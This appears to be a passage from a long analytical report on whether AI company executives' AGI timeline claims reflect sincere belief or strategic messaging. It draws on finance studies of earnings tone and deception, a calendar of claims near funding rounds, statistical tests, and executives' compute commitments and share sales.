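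Disappointing earnings alone don't show that the optimism was strategic. An executive who sincerely overrated the company would also write overly cheerful press releases and then miss expectations. The change in tone is better evidence, since a natural optimist has no reason to become gloomier just before receiving options. However, *Do managers alter the tone of their earnings announcements*, which covers 17,211 quarterly observations from 1998 to 2006, found no evidence that managers on average changed their tone before option awards or exercises. The two studies may measure tone differently or cover different companies, but their disagreement makes it risky to rely on the change in tone as evidence.

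An AI version of abnormal tone would be the part of an executive's stated timeline that technical progress can't explain. A researcher could compare how far a chief executive's date for AGI moved after a new AI model came out with how far a typical forecaster's date moved. But an earnings model can draw on accounts that every listed company has to publish, while there is no agreed formula for turning an AI model's test scores into a date for AGI. The chief executive may also have seen results that other forecasters haven't, so an unexplained change in the executive's timeline could come from that private information.

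### Looking for lies in earnings calls

In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) tried to detect deception from the words executives used on earnings calls. According to The Economist (2010), they analysed nearly 30,000 transcripts from September 2003 to May 2007.

To train their models, Larcker and Zakolyukina had to decide which calls were deceptive. They looked for companies that later had to correct their accounts and applied four alternative tests of whether the problem was serious. The test that sounds strictest required a formal investigation that ended in an enforcement release from the regulator. They assumed chief executives and finance chiefs had known when the accounts were false.

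Deceptive chief executives used extremely positive words more often, and mildly positive words and words expressing anxiety less often. They also referred more often to general knowledge and less often to shareholder value. Deceptive finance chiefs had a different pattern, using negations and extremely negative words more often.

On calls outside their training data, the models performed 6 to 16 per cent better than a random guess. That improvement is statistically significant, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. On the generous assumption that the best model correctly classifies 66 per cent of both deceptive and truthful calls, and if 5 calls in 100 are deceptive, it would flag about 3 deceptive calls and about 32 truthful ones. More than nine in ten of the flagged executives would therefore be innocent. A flag would multiply the odds that a call is deceptive by 0.66/0.34,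 a Bayes factor of slightly less than 2.

The models had some practical value. A portfolio of the companies whose finance chiefs had the highest deception scores returned 4 to 11 per cent a year less than expected, depending on the criteria used. The scores of chief executives, who make the timeline claims, produced no statistically significant result.

Larcker and Zakolyukina call their work exploratory, and they drew up some of their word lists after reading ten transcripts from quarters that companies later restated. Their labels are imperfect because a company that never got caught counts as truthful. Words associated with deception might partly reflect a business in trouble, whose executives would sound different even if they were honest. Investor relations consultants told the researchers that executives sometimes rehearse their answers extensively, which makes deception harder to detect.

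The models would probably do even worse on interviews about AGI. Someone who sincerely expects AI to cure most diseases, or to threaten humanity's survival, will use extreme language because the subject is extreme. Researchers also have no data to train on, because no company has ever had to restate an AGI forecast.

### Options held too long

Tone and timing can show that a message changes with the speaker's incentives. Economists have also tried to measure sincere overconfidence by looking at what executives do with their own money. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate developed the best-known measure in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), a study of 477 large US companies from 1980 to 1994.

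One version of Malmendier and Tate's measure treats chief executives as overconfident if they repeatedly keep stock options that have five years left to run when the share price is at least 67 per cent above the exercise price. For example, a chief executive whose option lets her buy shares at $100 when they trade at $167 can lock in a large gain and put the money somewhere safer. Ordinary investors might sensibly wait, since the option could become more valuable and they can spread their risks. A chief executive has more reason to exercise it because her salary, reputation and savings already depend heavily on one company, and she mostly can't diversify.

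Investment at companies run by these executives depended more on how much cash was available. This fits overconfidence, because an executive who thinks investors undervalue the shares will be reluctant to sell new ones and will invest most freely when the company can use its own money. In a later paper, *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Malmendier and Tate estimated that the odds of making an acquisition were 65 per cent higher under an overconfident chief executive.

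Researchers disagree about whether holding options reveals overconfidence. An executive might hold them because she knows good news is coming. Malmendier and Tate found that, on average, holders did no better by waiting than they would have by exercising their options and investing in the wider stock market. That makes better information a less likely explanation, but taxes or an unusual appetite for risk could also explain the choice. The 67 per cent threshold depends on assumptions about executives' outside wealth and attitude to risk, which researchers seldom observe. The measure can also identify only executives whose shares have already risen a lot, so it may partly capture past success.

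Edmans and colleagues point out that chief executives may keep vested equity to signal confidence in the company, retain voting power or satisfy the board's ownership rules. A strategic executive could therefore hold shares for the same reason she makes optimistic forecasts. But she would risk a loss if her optimism were false, so holding shares is still better evidence of belief than what she says in an interview.

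This measure reflects confidence in a company's shares, not confidence in an early date for AGI. An executive might expect AGI by 2028 but think that competition will destroy her company's profits, or expect it in 2045 but hold every share because she thinks ordinary software will make her rich. AI executives' trades in their own companies' shares are therefore useful evidence only alongside an account of how they expect AGI to affect the share price.

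### What AI timelines lack

Finance researchers can usually find out fairly soon whether optimism was justified, because companies publish new results every quarter. Huang and colleagues saw the effect of tone on the share price reverse within two quarters, and Larcker and Zakolyukina could check which accounts later had to be corrected. A claim that AGI will arrive in 2030 may go unchecked for years, and even then people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

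Researchers could study shorter-term forecasts, such as a promise to release a particular kind of AI agent within a year, to see whether an executive tends to be too optimistic about products. But a company has considerable control over its release dates, and an executive who reliably predicts next year's product may still predict AGI badly.

A second difficulty is that AI executives have legislators, customers and staff to think about as well as investors. In the finance studies, executives mainly wanted to affect the share price, and the researchers usually knew which direction would benefit them. A fixed vesting date removes the problem of chosen timing, but it doesn't remove these other audiences.

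Most leading AI laboratories have also been private. A private company has no daily share price, so nobody can measure how investors react in the 16 days after an interview or whether the reaction fades. Its executives, unlike those of listed companies, don't have to publish their trades and option awards. Outsiders may know that a funding round closed in March without knowing when negotiations began or when anybody's shares vested.

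Anthropic's listing should make some of this information available, but one company will provide far fewer than 337,547 news releases. Chief executives in the vesting study had an average of 2.4 vesting months a year. Suppose an AI executive makes two timeline claims in an ordinary month and, very generously, 20 per cent more in every vesting month. Over ten years, the expected number of claims in vesting months would be about 58 instead of 48. Chance alone would produce an excess that large roughly one time in ten.

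## Do claims cluster around funding rounds and launches?

People often begin to suspect that AI timeline claims are tied to fundraising when a claim and a funding announcement come close together. On 23 September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and nine days later OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round. In early January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. About two weeks later he was at the White House for the announcement of Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI.

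Anthropic announced its draft S-1 on Monday 1 June 2026 and published the post "When AI builds itself" that Thursday. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". They reported that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers wondered whether the company was creating hype before its offering.

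Favaro and Clark also supported a pause in AI development, provided several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop together. This is an odd message for investors in a company that makes its money from better models. But hardly anyone expected such an agreement, so the proposal put little of Anthropic's business at risk.

### A calendar of claims

The table lists twelve prominent claims, each with the company's nearest funding event and major launch. Funding events include rounds, large investments, share listings and filings. The time gaps are approximate.

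| When | Claim | Nearest funding event | Nearest major launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | Amodei: AI could seem like an educated person in 2–3 years | Amazon investment, 7 weeks later | Claude 2, 4 weeks earlier |
| Apr 2024 | Musk: AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | xAI's $6 billion round, 7 weeks later | Grok-1.5, under 2 weeks earlier |
| Sept 2024 | Altman: superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | $6.6 billion round, 9 days later | o1-preview, 11 days earlier |
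| Oct 2024 | Amodei: powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" | Amazon investment, 6 weeks later | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11 days later |
| Jan 2025 | Altman: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | Stargate, 2 weeks later | o3 preview, just over 2 weeks earlier |
| Jan 2025 | Amodei: AI better than people at almost everything in 2–3 years | $3.5 billion round, 6 weeks later | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 weeks later |
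| Jan 2025 | Hassabis: AGI "a handful of years away" | None | Gemini 2.0, 6 weeks earlier |
| Feb 2026 | Altman: superintelligence possible within two years | Round valuing OpenAI at $852 billion, completed in March | GPT-5.3-Codex, 2 weeks earlier |
| May 2026 | Hassabis: AGI in 2029 or 2030 | None | Google's developer conference, same week |
| June 2026 | Anthropic: self-improving AI could come soon | Draft S-1, 3 days earlier | Claude Fable 5, 5 days later |
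| Aug 2026 | Altman: a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026 | Reported fundraising talks, a month later | GPT-6 Astra, 1 week later |
| Aug 2026 | Musk: AI superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | SpaceX's listing, over 2 months earlier | Grok 4.6, under 3 weeks earlier |

Altman's September 2024 essay, the most famous example of a claim coinciding with a funding round, probably came too late to affect the price. Almost two weeks earlier, Bloomberg had reported that investors would value OpenAI at $150 billion, and the final valuation before the new money matched that figure. The date Altman gave, roughly 2030 to 2032, was also fairly distant, and he could have named a much earlier one if he wanted to excite investors.

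Stargate is a similar case. Altman told AI enthusiasts online to lower their expectations the day before the announcement, but he had made bolder claims two weeks earlier. Critics and defenders can therefore each cite a statement that supports their view.

Neither of Hassabis's claims came near a funding round, because Google funds DeepMind from its own profits. During the launch at Google's conference in May 2026, he said on stage that AGI was "on the horizon". He was more specific afterwards in an interview with Axios, where, according to NDTV, he gave the date of 2029 or 2030.

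Executives sometimes sound more cautious, which a study that collected only bold claims would miss. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AI, while Amodei was much bolder. In August 2025, within days of launching GPT-5, Altman said that AGI was "not a super useful term". In the TIME interview of August 2026, he gave his nearest date yet for AGI and also discussed the need to slow down frontier research.

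### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose a company has ten important events a year, and a critic draws a window around each, 30 days on either side. Each window covers 60 of 365 days, so a random day has about an 84 per cent chance of falling outside it. If the events fall at random too, the chance of falling outside all ten windows is 0.836¹⁰, or about 17 per cent. So about 83 per cent of days would be within 30 days of an event.

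If 20 claims were made on random days, about 17 would fall inside a window on average. All 20 would do so about 3 per cent of the time (0.834²⁰), so even that result would be only moderately surprising.

Real calendars can be worse than this because companies tend to avoid launching two big products in the same week, which spreads their events out. Ten evenly spaced events would be 36.5 days apart, and their windows would cover the whole year. Every claim would then count as "near an event", whatever the executive's motives.

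The share of days near an event depends heavily on choices the researcher makes:

| Events a year | 14-day window | 30-day window | 60-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 35% | 59% |
| 10 | 32% | 58% | 83% |
| 20 | 54% | 82% | 97% |

In the calendar above, ten of the twelve claims came within 30 days of a major launch by the same company. At ten launches a year, we would expect ten by chance alone. Counting Google's smaller updates in January 2025 would add an eleventh.

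Funding events are rarer than launches, so claims made near them should be stronger evidence of clustering. Excluding Hassabis, three of the remaining ten claims came within 30 days of a funding event, or four if OpenAI's early-2026 round is dated from its first announcement in late February. If each company has three funding events a year, about 42 per cent of days fall within 30 days of one. About four of the ten claims would then be expected to fall that close by chance, so these counts show no sign of clustering.

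But companies negotiate for weeks before they announce a round, so a critic could reasonably look at the 60 days before each event instead. Eight of the ten claims fall in those windows, which would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time. If the reported fundraising talks of September 2026 don't count as an event, the count drops to seven, which would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

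This is the most suspicious pattern in the calendar, but it is still weak evidence. The second window was tried after the first showed no pattern, and trying several windows makes a striking result by luck much more likely. Several of the claims are also well known partly because critics noticed their timing. The case would be much stronger if someone fixed the window in advance and found the same pattern in a complete set of claims.

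### Shuffling the dates

A permutation test does not assume that claims fall on random days. The researcher collects a speaker's claims about when one event will happen and labels each as near a funding round or not. She then calculates how much shorter the stated horizon is, on average, for claims near a round. Next she shuffles the labels among the claims thousands of times, recalculating the difference each time. If only 1 per cent of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it.

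In an invented example, three claims made near a round have horizons of 2, 2 and 3 years, and three others have horizons of 4, 5 and 6. There are 20 ways to choose three claims out of six, and every other choice gives a longer average than the three near the round, so the p-value is 1/20, or 5 per cent. With only six claims, no pattern could give a lower p-value.

The test is fair only if the labels could have been swapped. An executive who predicts the same date in 2023 and 2026 has a shorter horizon in 2026, so the researcher should compare predicted dates as well as horizons, and shuffle labels only among claims made within a few months of each other. The researcher should also shuffle five interviews from one press tour together, as a single claim.

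The analysis should also account for when executives have occasion to speak. They go to Davos every January and Google holds its conference every May, on dates fixed long in advance. Anthropic sent its March 2025 forecast to the White House three days after announcing a $3.5 billion round, but it was responding to a government request for comments by 15 March. It would be better to shuffle only among days when the executive was speaking in public anyway.

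### Missing and misdated claims

Quiet periods leave gaps in the record of executives' claims just when a researcher most wants them. Anthropic announced its draft S-1 under a securities rule that lets a company say little more than that it plans an offering. It made the S-1 public on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026) and began its roadshow on 10 November. It set its price on 18 November and began trading the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Companies usually stay cautious for another 25 days.

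In its prospectus, Anthropic made large claims without dates. It said it believed that AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", as quoted in KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. His message, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, includes no timeline.

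Altman was freer to talk because OpenAI had put off its own listing. On 1 December he appeared at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as the two companies expanded their partnership. He predicted that progress would accelerate again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of. Altman might have seemed to have become more bullish than Amodei that autumn, but the difference could be mostly due to legal limits on what Amodei could say.

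The remarks quoted in Rediff's *Sam Altman Predicts AI Will Fuel* (2026) contain no date for AGI either, although the deadline Altman had given TIME was only a month away. A launch can evidently produce a lot of excitement without a timeline claim.

Securities rules can also affect when people speak. Broadly, they let a company talk more freely until 30 days before it files publicly, provided it doesn't mention the offering. This gives a company a legal reason to publish anything dramatic early, so claims could bunch together before a filing and disappear afterwards even if nobody's beliefs changed. "When AI builds itself" came out almost five months before Anthropic's public filing, and Amodei's essay on slowing down came out 44 days before it.

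Press dates cause more ordinary mistakes. In September 2025, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported a claim that fits Altman's earlier essay. Fortune's website also carries the article with a date of 21 June 2026. A researcher who used the later date would record a new claim by Altman in the middle of that summer's rush to go public. Since Altman had spoken in February 2026 of superintelligence within two years, she would also wrongly conclude that he had lengthened his timeline. Nolan makes a smaller mistake by dating Anthropic's draft S-1 to the week before the June post instead of the same week.

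Existing lists of AGI predictions are not enough to show whether claims cluster. *When is AGI coming?* (Keegan and Molla, 2025) introduced a running tracker of predictions and asked readers to send in any it had missed. Readers are more likely to notice a prediction made at a big launch than one made halfway through a long podcast in a quiet month. A list built this way could show clustering even if executives talked about AGI at a constant rate.

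### The winter of 2024–25

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all began to sound as if AGI was closer between autumn 2024 and January 2025. Altman said in November that the rate of progress was continuing, and in January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Amodei said he was more confident than ever that powerful AI was close. Hassabis's estimate shortened from "as soon as 10 years" to "probably three to five years".

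Only Hassabis clearly moved his date, from about 2034 to between 2028 and 2030, a shift of at least four years. Altman expressed more confidence but gave no date in that sentence. Amodei wrote in his October essay, quoted by Forward Future, that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer. In January he estimated two to three years until AI was better than people at almost everything, or early 2027 to early 2028. His confidence rose, but the date he named did not get earlier.

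Altman announced Stargate in January, and Anthropic closed its funding round in March. These events don't seem to explain the change in tone, because Hassabis's tone changed most even though his laboratory wasn't raising money.

A better explanation is a technical result that all three men had seen. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. It scored about 70 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, roughly the level of people with doctorates in those fields. On 20 December the company announced o3, which did better still. OpenAI claimed that o3 could solve about a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which earlier models had solved almost none.

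A result like this can prompt both an executive's claim and a funding round. This is the main confounder in any calendar analysis, and a permutation test can't remove it, because shuffling the dates shows only that claims and funding rounds tend to occur close together in time.

Hassabis is an imperfect comparison. Google had just launched Gemini 2.0, its shareholders care about AI, and the head of a leading laboratory might not want to say "ten years" while his rivals say "two". In Fortune (2025), the German AI researcher Kristian Kersting offers a commercial motive for the industry's claims in general: businesses "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". That motive applies to Google too, but it doesn't explain why Hassabis changed his timeline that winter, since Google had been making such investments for years.

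Dates fixed in advance, like those in the vesting study, would help separate the explanations, and Anthropic's listing has created some. According to The Tech Portal, most existing shareholders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the offering, and the co-founders for up to 365. The 180-day period ends around mid-May 2027. If in April 2027 Amodei moved his date for powerful AI earlier, with no new model to explain the change, and then moved it later again in the summer, that would be more suspicious than anything in the calendar so far.

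### Comparing executives with outsiders

Another way to deal with the confounder is to use outside forecasters as a control group. If executives and outsiders both bring their dates forward by two years after a new model, the model is the likely cause. If only the executives do, the shift may have another cause.

This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, subtracts the control group's change from the executive's change. The two sides can define AGI differently, as long as each keeps its own definition throughout.

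Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a system must, among other things, pass a long adversarial conversation test and assemble a model car. The median answer was 2031 in December 2024. By July 2026 it was October 2032, which is 10 to 21 months later. Hassabis said in January 2025 that AGI was "a handful of years away", which implies about 2030 if a handful is five. In May 2026 he still said about 2030.

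His estimate therefore did not change while Metaculus's moved back by 10 to 21 months, so he became 10 to 21 months more optimistic relative to Metaculus. This result depends on which of his phrases from January 2025 one uses, so it does not clearly support the strategic-messaging hypothesis, even though he made the second claim during Google's conference. If he meant "three to five years", his starting date was between early 2028 and early 2030, and he had since moved it back by zero to two years. His shift relative to Metaculus then ranges from 21 months more optimistic to 14 months less.

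Two phrases Hassabis used in the same month can therefore give opposite answers. The calculation doesn't show that he shaded his claim in May 2026, and it couldn't have detected modest shading if he had.

In autumn 2024, Hassabis's date was about three years later than the Metaculus median, which is hard to explain if executives always exaggerate. By January 2025, his date was one to three years earlier than the median. The comparison is loose because the Metaculus definition may be easier to meet than his in some ways and harder in others.

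Other control groups are harder to use. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that the median expert on its panel expected AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. Its superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave 2047. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The twenty-year gap between the panel's forecast and Hassabis's is little evidence of whether he is being honest, but repeated surveys using the same definition could be a good way to track how forecasts change over time.

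Outsiders' forecasts can also be too slow. In a 2022 tournament run by the institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers expected AI to manage simple Python programming in about 2025, although existing models could probably already do it. The institute said in 2026 that its median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress.

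When an executive's date is earlier than the control group's, the control group may be the one that is wrong. If executives saw o3's results in November and outsiders saw them in late December, the executives would also have had an innocent reason to change their dates first. One check is whether the outsiders catch up once they have the same information. A gap that opens before a funding round and never closes, even as public evidence accumulates, would be more troubling.

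The executives' forecasts don't move together either. Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* notes that they were fairly similar less than two years earlier but had since diverged, with Hassabis suggesting that AGI might take another decade while Altman said it "kind of went whooshing by". The forecasts would probably agree more if every company simply wanted the nearest believable date. But strategy can also explain the divergence, because Google can fund itself and OpenAI can't. Different definitions of AGI explain at least part of it.

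### Deadlines that keep moving

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "around the end of next year". On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level "by the end of next year". Marcus (2026) compares these claims in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* and argues that Musk quietly pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. Marcus thinks Musk always errs in the direction that helps his share price.

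The second prediction leaves out physical work, but being superhuman at every digital task is arguably a harder standard than being smarter than any one person. Still, someone whose first prediction failed ought to explain what went wrong before making the second, and the post that Marcus quotes contains no such explanation.

A simple way to compare such cases is to divide the number of months a predicted date has moved by the number of months that have passed. The result, which could be called slippage, is 0 if the speaker keeps the same date and 1 if the date always stays equally far away.

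| Forecaster | First date | Later date | Time between claims | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | 29 months | 0.8 |
| Amodei | 2025–26 | 2027–28 | 17 months | About 1 |
| Hassabis | About 2030 | About 2030 | 16 months | About 0 |
| Legg | About 2027 | 2028 | 12 years | About 0.1 |
| Metaculus median | 2031 | October 2032 | 19 months | 0.5–1.1 |

A moving deadline can be an ordinary response to slower progress than expected. Metaculus forecasters, who weren't raising money, pushed their date back about as fast as Musk did. Daniel Kokotajlo also moved his date back. His AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. His own estimate was already somewhat later than 2027, and by that November he was saying "around 2030".

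A forecaster can rationally give the same horizon every year. If AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited, the expected wait is always 1/0.2, or five years. Someone who believed this would sincerely say "about five years" in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

This defence doesn't help Musk much. In 2024 he based his prediction on software breakthroughs and on computing hardware that was growing roughly tenfold every six to nine months. Steady growth implies a schedule, and people who fall behind a schedule should learn from it. His record suggests a persistent bias, but not necessarily a dishonest one. He made the first claim seven weeks before xAI closed a funding round and the second more than two months after SpaceX had gone public, so a particular round doesn't seem to produce these predictions. He might be an extreme optimist, or he might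 always want to support the value of his companies.

Amodei's slippage of about 1 is misleading because he predicted different events. In 2023 he was predicting AI that could hold an hour of educated conversation, and by 2025 he was predicting AI that could beat people at almost everything. His dates for "powerful AI" are more comparable, and they hardly moved over the months that can be checked. In October 2024 he said it could come as early as 2026. In February 2025 he wrote that it would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, and Anthropic's submission to the White House that March was consistent with this. Anthropic gave roughly the same date before and after a $3.5 billion funding round.

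Legg has kept to his date for much longer. His forecast from the end of 2011 implied even odds of AGI by about 2027, and in October 2023 he told Patel there was a 50 per cent chance by 2028. In between, Google bought DeepMind, and AI grew from an academic speciality into an enormous industry. The funding conditions of any particular year therefore can't have determined his forecast. But he already had a stake in the subject in 2011, as the co-founder of a young company that needed investors, and a forecaster who has become known for a date may be reluctant to change it.

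## Do executives act on their stated timelines?

Executives' financial decisions can be better evidence of their beliefs than their interviews, because acting on a false belief is expensive. But a decision reveals a belief only when the executive bears its cost and would benefit only if the claim is true.

Suppose an executive can spend $10 million of her own money on an asset that will be worth $40 million if AGI arrives by 2030 and nothing if it doesn't. She breaks even on average if the chance of AGI by 2030 is 25 per cent (10/40). If she buys the asset, she presumably thinks the chance is higher than that.

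The purchase is much weaker evidence of what she believes if someone else pays for it. If investors put up $9 million and she still receives the whole gain, she should buy at any probability above 2.5 per cent. Similarly, if publicity from the purchase raised the value of her shares by $8 million whether or not AGI arrived, her net cost would be $2 million and her break-even probability 5 per cent. If the asset would be worth $15 million even without AGI, she should buy it whatever she expects.

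### Compute commitments

AI companies' largest bets are on compute, the processing power they need to train and run their models. In September 2026, Reuters saw a draft prospectus in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80 per cent of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the total had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November. That figure includes payments as late as 2045, but Anthropic expects to incur about half of it before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

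OpenAI has no public filing, so outsiders estimate its obligations by adding up the deals they know about. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), based on a small contract tracker, puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion. The tracker lists only $671.5 billion for Anthropic, a quarter less than the company's own figure, so it may be missing some of OpenAI's obligations too. IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* reports an estimate by an analyst at the research firm Bernstein that OpenAI's disclosed deals imply $614 billion of spending by 2030 if every project goes ahead on schedule.

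| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Total commitments | $900.9 billion | $730.4 billion |
| Spending by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | $614 billion |
| Basis | Company filing | Outside estimates |
| Cancellation terms | Largely disclosed | Mostly undisclosed |

OpenAI also told investors in February 2026 that its compute bill would be about $600 billion, and in a July presentation it projected $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). But these projections are still statements rather than actions, and OpenAI can revise them without paying anyone.

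Some of the contracts are firm. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and Mint's *Explained* notes that it must pay the difference if it uses less. By contrast, Anthropic's agreements with xAI could cost up to $84.5 billion through 2029, but it can cancel most of them with 90 days' notice. If the spending were spread evenly over three years, 90 days of it would cost about $7 billion, so the headline figure overstates the bet about twelvefold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total in early November was subject to conditions or termination rights.

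Even the firm contracts can pay off without AGI. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. That was more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by a little over half to match that cost. Anthropic has other costs too, but at its recent rate of growth it could hope to reach that level by selling better programming tools.

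At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a much stronger claim, that AI models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. The commitments are consistent with that forecast, but also with a belief that useful AI will keep improving for a decade. They make it hard to believe that Anthropic's leaders privately expect demand for AI to collapse.

How a company uses its compute is better evidence of its expectations. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute, with less than a third going to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. An executive who thought progress was about to stall would have reason to cut that spending. But an AI company also has to train better models to keep its customers from switching to rivals, so the spending doesn't imply a particular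 timeline.

### Skin in the game, and whose it is

The RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treats spending by the largest technology companies as an implicit forecast. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. By comparison, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. The review calls the present spending "skin in the game" that distinguishes this boom from earlier ones.

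But the review also warns of circularity, because the companies with the largest investments often make the most aggressive timeline claims. An executive might predict AGI soon, use that prediction to raise money and spend the money on data centres. If commentators then cite the data centres as proof that insiders expect AGI soon, they are counting the same claim twice. Three AI models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the review under human direction, so it isn't wholly independent of the industry, though this warning is unflattering to the companies.

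Much of the money also belongs to investors, who will bear most of the loss if the forecasts behind this spending prove wrong. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its public filing and still had $131 billion. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

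Suppliers also carry some of the risk. When Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft in November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reports. The chip maker Broadcom helped Anthropic lease equipment by promising to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying, and UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion.

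Executives with large shareholdings do have something to lose. If Anthropic failed because it had bought too much compute, its founders could lose most of their wealth. But they can't lose more than their shares are worth, and their possible gains are enormous. A gamble on rapid progress might therefore appeal to them even if they thought it would probably fail.

Fear of rivals can also justify heavy spending at modest probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion would lose everything if a competitor built AGI first, and that spending $80 billion would keep it in the race. If its leaders thought there was a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, the expected loss from staying out would be $100 billion, so the spending would make sense. They might then tell the public that AGI by 2030 was likely, and nobody could refute them from their budget. The RAND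 review raises this possibility too, and adds that the largest companies have few comparably attractive investments.

### Google's cautious spenders

If spending revealed timelines, Google's leaders would seem to have shorter timelines than they admit. In November 2025 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, acknowledged "elements of irrationality" in the AI investment boom. Weeks earlier, Alphabet had raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $91 billion and $93 billion. Google also kept building after Hassabis sounded cautious at Davos in January 2026.

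Pichai had already given a simpler explanation in July 2024, when he told financial analysts that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Google can use spare data centres for its search and cloud businesses, but falling behind in AI could threaten both. An executive who reasons this way would spend heavily whether he expected AGI in 2028 or 2045.

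Google pays for this largely from its own profits, so its spending comes closer to meeting the first half of the standard than a start-up's does. But the data centres would still be useful if AGI were decades away, so the spending doesn't meet the second half.

### Share sales and pledges

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Amodei sold 3,378,378 shares at the offer price of $83, for about $280 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. He kept about 239 million, including stock units and shares in trusts, so he sold roughly 1.4 per cent of his stake.

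The sale is weak evidence of what Amodei expects, since he may only have wanted to spread his risk. He kept the rest of his shares, but that isn't very informative either, because the offering's rules stop the founders from selling most of their shares for months.

Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* that the seven founders together filed to sell $1.96 billion of stock. The headline is a little unfair, since the Amodeis sold at a price that Anthropic had set before trading began, and Tangermann concedes that the founders' motives are impossible to determine. The founders can sell up to 29 per cent of their holdings after the company's first earnings report. Their decisions then will be more informative because they will have a real choice, but, like executives' decisions to hold on to stock options, those decisions will mostly reflect confidence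 in the shares.

Altman's shareholdings are even less useful as evidence. He told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The company's employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors through a tender offer in October 2025, although OpenAI had authorised sales of more than $10 billion. Employees' timelines are hard to infer from these sales. Keeping shares might be a sign of confidence, but an employee who expects AGI in twenty years might also hold because revenue is growing, and one who expects it in two might sell to enjoy the money while it still matters.

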